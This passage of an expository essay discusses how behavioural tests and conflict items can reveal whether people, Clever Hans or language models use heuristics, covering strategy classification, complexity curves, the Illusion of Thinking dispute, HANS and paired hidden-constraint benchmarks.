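Take-the-best chooses A because of the trade fairs, while the weighted sum chooses B, by 5 to 4. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight descriptions of a city, and so 28 pairs of different descriptions. The two strategies disagree only on this pair. If the weighted sum were the intended rule and a test included each pair once, a person who always used take-the-best would score 96%. The pair they would get wrong is a conflict item, but a single answer to it might be a slip.

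Bröder and Schiffer (2003), in *Bayesian Strategy Assessment in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, worked out how to classify one person at a time while allowing for slips. The researcher chooses a few types of item, presents each several times and writes down what every candidate strategy predicts. Suppose that a person following a strategy departs from it by accident with probability ε, which can't exceed one half. If c of their n choices match the predictions, the probability of that series of choices is

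(1 − ε)^c × ε^(n − c)

When a strategy predicts a tie, each choice contributes a factor of one half to the likelihood. The researcher then assigns the person to the strategy that makes their choices most likely.

The example above can serve as one type of item. In a second type, City A has only trade fairs and City B has only a university. A third candidate strategy might count the cues in each city's favour.

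| Strategy | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | A | A |
| Weighted sum | B | A |
| Counting cues | B | Tie |

Suppose someone sees ten items of each type and chooses A nine times out of ten on both. Take-the-best matches 18 of the 20 choices. With ε at 0.1, the probability of those choices is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015. The weighted sum matches ten of the 20, so its best value of ε is one half and the probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Counting cues does no better. The choices are more than 1,500 times as likely under take-the-best as under either of the other strategies.

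Bröder and Schiffer supported the method with simulations and an experiment that recorded which information people looked up. The method's main weakness is that it can choose only among the strategies the researcher has listed. A person who follows some other rule will be classified as using the closest listed strategy, unless the researcher also checks whether that strategy fits well enough to be credible.

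The second type of item did nothing to separate take-the-best from the weighted sum, but it did help to separate the weighted sum from counting cues. With more strategies on the list it becomes hard to choose good items by eye. Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, automated the choice. For every possible item, a program calculates what each strategy predicts, which can include how long the decision takes and how confident the person feels as well as what they choose. It puts these measures on a common scale and treats each strategy's predictions as a point in space. The distance between two strategies on that item is

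d = √[(difference in choice)² + (difference in time)² + (difference in confidence)²]

The program averages this distance over all pairs of strategies and picks the items with the largest averages. Jekel and colleagues simulated data from known strategies and identified the correct strategy more often with these items than with a representative sample of items. The advantage was largest when they had few measures.

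A benchmark meant to estimate how often a model will be right in ordinary use should contain items in the proportions in which they ordinarily occur. Such a benchmark is unlikely to be good at revealing the model's strategy, because that requires finding the odd cases, such as the one pair in 28, and repeating them. Researchers who suspect a language model of using a heuristic therefore usually write special test items.

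### Marr's levels

David Marr's *Vision* (1982) gave the standard account of what a purely functional description of a mind or machine leaves out. It distinguished three levels of explanation. The computational level covers which output belongs to each input and what purpose this serves. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and the steps it carries out. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. It might represent numbers in decimal or binary, using a different procedure for each, and it might be built from gears or electronics.

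Accuracy belongs to the first level because it compares outputs with right answers. A child who counts from one and a child who remembers the answer both compute addition, but they use different algorithms. The right answer to any addition problem is the same for both, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as solution times or how their errors increase as the problems get harder. A child who picks the longer decimal as the larger is computing a different function from the one the teacher has in mind. Accuracy can reveal this, but only if the test includes a pair in which the shorter decimal is larger.

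The second kind of difference matters more for predicting mistakes. Counting from one is slow but will still work on larger numbers if the child is patient, whereas the decimal rule will keep failing however carefully the child applies it.

### Is a heuristic always inferior?

Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that a method that ignores information isn't necessarily worse than one that uses it. In his view, how good a heuristic is depends on how well it suits the environment in which someone uses it.

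If the weights in the city example were 4, 2 and 1 instead of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker cues could no longer outweigh the strongest one, because 2 + 1 is less than 4. Take-the-best and the weighted sum would then agree on the last of the 28 pairs too. In an environment with weights like these, take-the-best gives the same answers as the weighted sum with less effort.

A simpler method can even do better than a more thorough one. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared strategies on 20 real data sets, on subjects ranging from house prices to school drop-out rates. They fitted each strategy to half of the cases and tested it on the other half. On the cases used for fitting, multiple regression, a standard statistical method for finding the best weights, got 77% correct and take-the-best got 75%. On the new cases, take-the-best got 71% correct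 and regression got 68%, although take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 cues and regression used 7.7.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explained this by dividing a method's errors into bias and variance. Bias is error from assumptions that don't match the world, and variance is error from fitting chance features of a particular sample. Regression has to estimate how the cues work together, and with a small sample those estimates can easily reflect chance. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues, so it has some bias but less variance, which makes it more accurate overall when data are scarce.

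But regression without any correction for small samples is a weak baseline. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) built a range of models with ordinary regression at one end and heuristics such as take-the-best at the other. The models in between, which gave some information less weight without discarding it, did best in all the simulations. This weakens the claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself, but it doesn't affect Gigerenzer's more important point that nobody can call a heuristic inferior without saying where it will be used and what the alternative is.

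The 1999 contest also tested each strategy on cases from the same data set that had supplied the cue order, so it was an in-distribution test. A benchmark is also an environment, and a shortcut may suit it as well as take-the-best suits German cities. But someone who learned from those cities that trade fairs indicate a large population could do badly in a country that holds its fairs in small towns, and they could not tell this from their score on the German cities.

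## Does the way errors grow with problem complexity reveal the procedure?

The time first-graders took to add two numbers gave psychologists a clue to how the children did it, and errors can provide similar clues. Someone who works through a problem step by step should make more mistakes when it needs more steps, but guessing from a single cue might work equally well however long the full solution is.

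Some researchers hope that a measure of complexity could make it unnecessary to know the strategy. One version uses the amount of work a problem requires of a computer to predict how often people will solve it. Another defines ability as success across many environments, each weighted by its complexity, so by definition the strategy doesn't matter.

### Predicting success from hardness

One test case is the knapsack problem. Each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to find the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit. No known method solves every large instance quickly, but some instances are much easier than others.

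An obvious approach is the greedy algorithm, which takes items in order of their value per unit of weight. Suppose the limit is 10 and there are three items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |

The greedy algorithm takes A, which leaves no room for anything else, and ends with a value of 12. The best selection is B and C, worth 18. The Sahni-k algorithm tries every choice of k items first and then fills the remaining space greedily. With k = 1, one of its attempts starts with B. A no longer fits, so it adds C and gets 18. The smallest k that finds the best selection measures how hard the instance is. It is 1 here, and 0 wherever the greedy algorithm finds the best selection on its own.

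In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) had 20 people attempt eight knapsack instances twice each. Participants found the best selection in 37% of attempts, with success rates from 3% on the hardest instance to 74% on the easiest. Success fell as k rose, as it had in an earlier experiment with 124 people. The results also rule out two procedures, because participants did better than the greedy algorithm and better than picking full knapsacks at random, which would have succeeded about 10% of the time.

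However, success also fell with the number of items, the number of possible selections and the correlation between values and weights, which makes items harder to rank. With only eight instances, Murawski and Bossaerts could not separate the effect of k from the effect of arithmetic mistakes. Searching too little, forgetting earlier attempts or dividing incorrectly could each have produced the same decline.

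The record of people's clicks was more informative. In their first few steps, participants favoured the items with the most value per unit of weight, much as the greedy algorithm does. They then swapped items in and out, but rarely removed a wrong item they had added early. On average, each participant visited 3.6% of the possible selections, while all 20 together visited 42%. Murawski and Bossaerts concluded that no "representative heuristic" described them all, so the average success rate again combined different strategies.

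Even the direction of the trend depended on whether answers were scored by exact solutions or by value. People's selections were worth 97% of the best possible value on average, and they came closest to it on the instances that the fewest people solved exactly (a correlation of 0.84 across the eight instances).

Researchers at the University of Melbourne later tested measures of hardness that do not depend on the type of problem. They gave 23 people 72 travelling salesperson problems, which ask whether any route through 20 cities is within a target length. Another 24 people got 64 satisfiability problems, which ask whether five yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. The researchers compared the results with earlier ones for knapsack problems that asked whether a selection of items could reach a target value.

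In all three problems, the answer is nearly always yes when the constraints are loose and nearly always no when they are tight. Near the threshold between the two, either answer is about equally likely, and computer algorithms take longest. People also did worst there. Their odds of a right answer near the threshold were 12% of the odds elsewhere for the salesperson problem, 21% for satisfiability and 27% for the knapsack. Someone who answers 90% of problems correctly elsewhere would therefore answer about 52%, 65% and 70% correctly near the threshold.

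A second measure, which applies to single instances, is the gap between the target and the best achievable result. For example, it is harder to tell whether a route under 100 km exists when the shortest route is 99 km than when it is 70 km. This gap accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between salesperson problems, 47% for knapsack problems and 17% for satisfiability problems.

These are impressive predictions from a theory developed for computers, with no assumptions about human memory. They could be enough for a regulator who wants to know which financial products are too complicated for their buyers. But a drop in accuracy near the threshold does not show that people were working the problems out. Suppose someone counts the conditions in a satisfiability problem and answers yes if there are few and no if there are many. They would be right almost every time at the extremes and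 about half the time near the threshold, so their accuracy would also be lowest on the hardest problems.

The researchers could rule out some procedures by looking at problems where no combination worked. Someone trying combinations at random would never find a solution, so they should search for equally long whether or not the target was nearly achievable. But people's search times depended on how close the target was to being achievable. The researchers inferred that people used logic to discard whole groups of combinations at once. Several methods do that, and the researchers left distinguishing them to later work.

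### A definition of ability that leaves out the procedure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that could compare humans, animals and any kind of machine. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward is bounded. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program.

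Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so success in simple environments counts most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it could only play chess. A basic program that tracks which actions have earned rewards would score higher.

The weights measure complexity, which can differ from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing will succeed in it.

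They also state that the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". This lets it cover many kinds of agent, and it means that two agents that earn the same rewards everywhere have the same intelligence, however they choose their actions. A heuristic that fails in some environment lowers the agent's score, since the sum includes every computable environment, but the loss can be negligible. If total rewards can't exceed 1, an agent that fails only in one environment with a complexity of 30 bits loses less than a billionth of a point. The measure also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Any practical test would have to sample environments, and might include none where the heuristic fails.

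### When equally complex tasks are not equally hard

Complexity is a less reliable guide to the performance of language models. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding a shift of 12 takes as many steps as decoding a shift of 13, so a person who had learned the method could do both. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, decoded at least half of the messages correctly for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but less than 3% for every other shift. Those three shifts are the most common in internet text, where people often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

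Accuracy also depended on how likely the correct answer was as a sentence. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. All five models in the study were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer in internet text.

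McCoy and colleagues had predicted these effects from the way developers train language models, which is mainly to predict the next word of a text. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so how common that output is should make no difference. But if the model is slightly unsure how to decode the letters, it can choose a more common word instead. Suppose "chanted" is three times as likely as "changed" based on the letters alone, but "changed" is ten times as likely in that sentence. The combined odds are then 10 to 3 for the wrong word. GPT-4 made this mistake, writing that names "were changed for security reasons" when the correct word was "chanted".

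The results show that GPT-4 did not reliably apply the letter-by-letter method to every cipher, but they fit several other explanations. It might have memorized letter pairs for the common shifts, or used a general method that it carried out badly and corrected towards likely text. Claude 3, another of the models, also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but it still did best on a shift of 13.

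McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models could never do the harder ones. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but the gap between them reappeared when the tasks were made harder, such as by having it sort words that all began with "i". On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Accuracy scores alone would have hidden another difference. When o1 formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words, it was almost perfect at both, but used far more tokens (words or pieces of words) on the rarer second-letter version.

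Measures of hardness that work for computer algorithms may not carry over to language models either. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) ranked satisfiability problems by a measure of hardness checked on six solving programs. The ranking did not consistently predict language models' accuracy.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Many people took the study, which Apple researchers published in June 2025, as proof that language models cannot reason.

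In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles are swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

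Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero beyond a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were far below their token limit. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, even though they then only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

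Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came from the design of the tests. The comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote, pointed out that the study had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. It also argued that models were cutting long answers short, citing another user's attempt to repeat the Tower of Hanoi test, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always wrote a correct one.

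The objection about River Crossing is right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles from a revised version. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The argument about length is weaker, because by Lawsen's own estimate a list of moves would reach the 64,000-token limit only at 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that had stopped early would instead have left a correct but unfinished list.

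The programs show that the models could give a solution as code. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the internet, so a model could write one from memory and still be unable to carry out its steps. Lawsen also ran too few trials for a firm estimate of how often models write a correct program.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether long answers caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length was not the only cause. But splitting up the task did not reduce the total number of moves, and a single mistake still spoiled the solution.

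Their River Crossing results were very different. They used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy at any size. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so every actor is always with their own agent. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, all following the same pattern. With a boat for three, two pairs can't travel together, and the solver has to search for a less obvious sequence.

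The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude could solve a Tower of Hanoi that took 31 moves but not a River Crossing that took 11, perhaps because large River Crossing puzzles are rarer online. They warned that nobody can tell which of two puzzles is harder for a language model from their computational complexity alone, without knowing the model's training data.

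### What a sudden collapse can show

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) states the inference behind much of this debate, which is that a model driven by heuristic pattern matching should collapse abruptly as problems get more complex. But a model that follows a correct procedure and occasionally slips can collapse too. If it gets each move right with probability p, and slips are independent, its chance of solving a puzzle with n disks in the fewest moves is

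p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

With 99% accuracy per move, the model usually solves the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but almost never with nine, although it uses the same procedure for both. The drop looks sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that even an ideal reasoning model should lose accuracy exponentially as the number of steps grows.

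By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in per-move accuracy can greatly increase the problem size at which a model's performance collapses. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises success on eight disks from 8% to 77%. The models in the Apple study date from early 2025, so we can infer little about current models from the sizes at which those models failed.

The assumption that errors occur independently and at a constant rate per step is only a simple baseline. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models' per-step accuracy is not constant over long tasks, and that models may correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks, concludes that runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

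Some of Apple's results are also evidence against a constant error rate. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 correct moves with 10. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come after the same number of moves, on average, in both puzzles. Each move may have been harder to get right in larger puzzles, or the model may have changed its approach for them. The drop in reasoning would fit the second explanation, but it doesn't show what the new approach was.

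The position of the first mistake is therefore more informative than the collapse, and the type of mistake can be even more informative. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and has it write down both its move and the resulting arrangement of the disks. This distinguishes a model that chose the wrong move from one that chose correctly but lost track of the disks.

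Accuracy that doesn't collapse as problems get larger doesn't prove good reasoning either, because a heuristic could be right 90% of the time at every size. On satisfiability problems, a model can also score well by answering "satisfiable" too often if most of the problems are satisfiable. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B gave that answer for about 88% of the problems that had no solution. The paper therefore also asked for a setting of the variables that met all the conditions, which is much harder to guess.

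Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) also asked for such solutions in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, using problems on both sides of the threshold. GPT-4o and three other standard models fell to about 10% accuracy near it. They also did better on problems with many solutions, as they would if they were partly guessing. DeepSeek-R1 did much better near the threshold, and its accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. R1 therefore probably didn't succeed by lucky guessing, but many kinds of systematic search could produce the same results. Hazra and colleagues inferred from R1's written reasoning that it was exploring a tree of possibilities and backtracking from dead ends.

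Complexity curves can therefore rule out some procedures, such as random guessing or a perfectly reliable algorithm, but they usually fit several others. They are more useful when researchers also vary something else that a heuristic would respond to. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses, describing either plausible or implausible events. On easy questions about the least nested sentences, models that answered without extended reasoning got 99% right for plausible sentences and 95% for implausible ones. On easy questions about sentences two levels more complex, they got 84% and 67% right. The widening gap suggests that, as the grammar became harder to follow, the models relied more on what usually happens, though medium-difficulty questions showed almost no gap at that higher level.

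## Which behavioural tests can expose a heuristic?

In 1904, a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed able to add, read, name musical notes and work out the day of the week. About forty people got answers from him, so a trick by his owner, Mr von Osten, was not an obvious explanation.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst noticed that in all the public performances, the questioner knew the answer. *Clever Hans* describes how he changed that. In one test, he and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst then repeated each problem with the answer known.

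| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Find a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue could not explain the failures. Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst tested the senses in turn to find out what, beginning with sight. He fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

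The cue was a head movement. People bent forward a little after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, usually without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst could get any answer he wanted by making these movements on purpose, and could make Hans fail by suppressing them.

A horse can answer arithmetic questions without doing arithmetic if it taps until the questioner, who is counting the taps, raises their head at the right number. Pfungst identified this heuristic as a possible explanation for the success of the horse Clever Hans, then set up conflict items, on which the heuristic and real arithmetic would lead to different answers.

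The method depends on careful controls. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. If Pfungst had counted those trials as "not seen", as von Osten did, Hans would have seemed to be right about 53% of the time without seeing anyone, and the visual cue would have looked unnecessary. In the calendar test, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right although the questioner did not know the answers, but his keeper, who did know them, was standing nearby. More than a century later, Beran (2012) complains in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many animal studies still pass peer review without proper controls for accidental cues.

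### Three heuristics for reading sentences

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used the same method on language models. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models were relying on three heuristics when they answered "implied".

| Heuristic | Answer "implied" if the second sentence | Example where this is wrong |
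|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | contains only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." |

MNLI, a standard data set for training and testing such models, gave reason to suspect these heuristics. In its training set, 2,158 examples supported the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradicted it, so a model that used the heuristic would be right on 89% of these examples.

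McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs. The heuristics it tests give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. They chose the words so that every sentence was plausible. A pair such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" would have been useless, because a model could reject the second sentence as absurd without using the first.

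"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best and scored 84% on MNLI. All four were almost perfect on the pairs where the heuristics gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on the pairs where the heuristics gave the wrong one. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

A model that scores this far below chance must be following some rule, because one that simply found the sentences difficult would score about 50%. Human results support this reading. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was "implied" (75%) or "not implied" (77%).

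The named heuristics only approximate what BERT did. It got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. Both are cases of lexical overlap, so BERT did not follow that heuristic for every kind of sentence. Other research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues thought that training on MNLI had not led it to use this ability for inference.

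With 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS added to its training data, BERT did very well on HANS, while its accuracy on MNLI, the standard benchmark, rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A large change in how the model handled these sentences therefore had almost no effect on the standard score.

The new training could also create new heuristics. In one experiment, BERT's training data included many passive sentences with the correct answer "not implied", but none with the correct answer "implied". BERT then scored 0% on passives where the correct answer was "implied", probably because it had learned that a passive means "not implied".

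### Pairs with and without a hidden constraint

HANS could detect that opposite bias because it includes items on which the original heuristics give the right answer. Many tests leave out such items, so they can't detect, for example, a model that always recommends driving.

Li and colleagues designed their study around this problem. Each of their scenarios contains a hidden constraint, an unstated requirement such as needing the car at the car wash. They pair each scenario with a version in which the requirement no longer applies. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk. Ideally the two versions form a minimal pair, differing by one small edit that changes the right answer.

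Let pA be the probability that a model chooses the constrained action (driving) when the constraint is active, and pR the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed. The model's selectivity is

S = pA − pR

A model that always gets both versions right has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. A model that always says "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0. A model that always says "walk" also has S = 0.

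There are two ways to go wrong. Under-activation, UA = 1 − pA, is missing a constraint that applies. Over-activation, OA = pR, is obeying one that doesn't. Li and colleagues also average the accuracy on the two versions, and call the result selective balanced accuracy:

SBA = ½[pA + (1 − pR)]

A conventional test with only active constraints reports pA. The amount by which this exceeds the balanced score is

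pA − SBA = ½pA − ½(1 − pR) = ½[pR − (1 − pA)] = ½(OA − UA)

So the conventional score is too high if the model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them, and too low if it misses them more often. If the two errors are equally common, the score can be accurate by chance.

Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the constrained action when there was a reason to (pA = 1.00), but it also chose it in 18% of the cases where that reason had been removed (pR = 0.18). Its selectivity was therefore 0.82, and its balanced accuracy was ½(1.00 + 0.82) = 0.91. Under-activation was zero and over-activation was 0.18, so the conventional score of 1.00 was too high by ½ × 0.18 = 0.09.

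These figures come from CORE-100, the second of two benchmarks in the study. The first, HOB, is broader. Its 500 prompts combine several misleading cues (a place is close, cheap, quick or has a suitable-sounding name) with several types of hidden constraint. Fourteen models averaged 84% when the constraint was active. On presence constraints (an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash), they averaged only 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% on the other types. On 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest.

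Average accuracy fell to 74% when the constraint was removed, which suggests over-activation. But the two versions of a HOB scenario often differ in more than the constraint. Their lengths differ by ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers audited met their standard for a minimal pair.

CORE-100 contains 100 pairs of items. The two versions in each pair have different best actions, and at least four of five human raters had to agree on the best action for each version. In one pair, the only change is from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The researchers fixed the items before testing any model on them, then ran ten models on each version seven times.

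| Model | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
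| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

All ten models over-activated more than they under-activated, so the conventional score (pA) overstated their performance, by between 0.04 and 0.11. Ranking by selectivity instead of pA moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth, DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, and the margin was well within the statistical uncertainty. The human score is also too high, because the same ratings were used to remove any scenario that divided the raters.

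Selectivity gives the two errors equal weight, which may not suit every use. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking to the car wash means going home for the car. A user who cares only about failed errands could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1. But they would be choosing a cautious model, whose perfect score may not have come from working out what each errand required.

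### How the answer changes with distance

Pairs compare two points. Li and colleagues also varied the strength of a cue continuously, using seven open-weight models, whose answer probabilities anyone can read off directly. They placed the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

s = ln[P(walk) / P(drive)]

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where distance ought to matter.

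If the need for the car determined the answer, s for the car wash would be negative and roughly the same at every distance. In all seven models, it instead fell with distance much as it did for coffee, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. The need for the car only moved the whole curve down. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B had an s of 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The model did not favour driving to the car wash until the distance reached 2 kilometres.

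GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred driving for all six wordings of the original car-wash question. Its curve for the car wash also fell with distance, but started lower. Even for coffee 10 metres away, this model favoured walking by odds of only about 5 to 2, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to make it favour driving. Judged on the car-wash question alone, it would have seemed to be the only model that understood the errand, but it chose the right action only 48% of the time on the presence constraints in CORE-100.

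A model that adds up a cue and a constraint in this way can still be reliable if it gives the constraint enough weight. When the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not do the job, or how far someone would have to carry a heavy purchase, the curves again tended to have similar shapes, but most models chose correctly at every value. The sweeps show how the answer depends on the input, but not what computation inside the model produces that dependence.

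### Remedies and graders need pairs too

A change that makes a model more cautious about everything will look like an improvement on a one-sided test. Li and colleagues tried several instructions that might help, such as listing the conditions for success before answering. One of the twelve comparisons planned in advance showed a reliable gain in selectivity, of only 0.04.

Another instruction told the model to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable. When the constraint was active, DeepSeek R1 was about as accurate with this prompt as without it. But its over-activation rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, which a conventional test would have missed.

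Overall averages can mislead in the same way. The share of HOB prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right ten times out of ten rose from 51% to 58% when it was instructed to list conditions. The whole gain came from prompts without an active constraint. On prompts with one, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share fell from 67% to 57%.

The grader can also be wrong. Researchers often use a language model to mark free-form answers and tell it what each question is meant to test. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the hidden constraint for both versions of a pair, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions with the constraint removed. It made no such errors when it received only the question, the right answer and the response.

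### Changing the surface of a problem

A different kind of test keeps the structure of a problem and changes details that shouldn't make it harder, such as names and numbers. The tester only has to assume that a model with a general method would do about equally well on every version, and doesn't have to name a particular heuristic.

An influential early example was *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range for the new versions, possibly because the original questions had leaked into the training data. When the researchers inserted a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, accuracy fell by up to 65%. They inferred that language models could not reason logically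 and were imitating steps from their training data.

That conclusion went beyond the evidence, even for the models of 2024. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B barely fell when the names and numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasised the spread between versions, with gaps of more than 12 points between the best and worst sets for one model and about 15 for another. But if a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on a set of 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Among 50 such sets, the gap between the best and worst scores will typically be about 18 points. A model that applied the right method and made occasional errors could therefore produce the spread they observed. The irrelevant clause is better evidence of a heuristic, because a model that uses every number in the question will make a predictable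 mistake on it.

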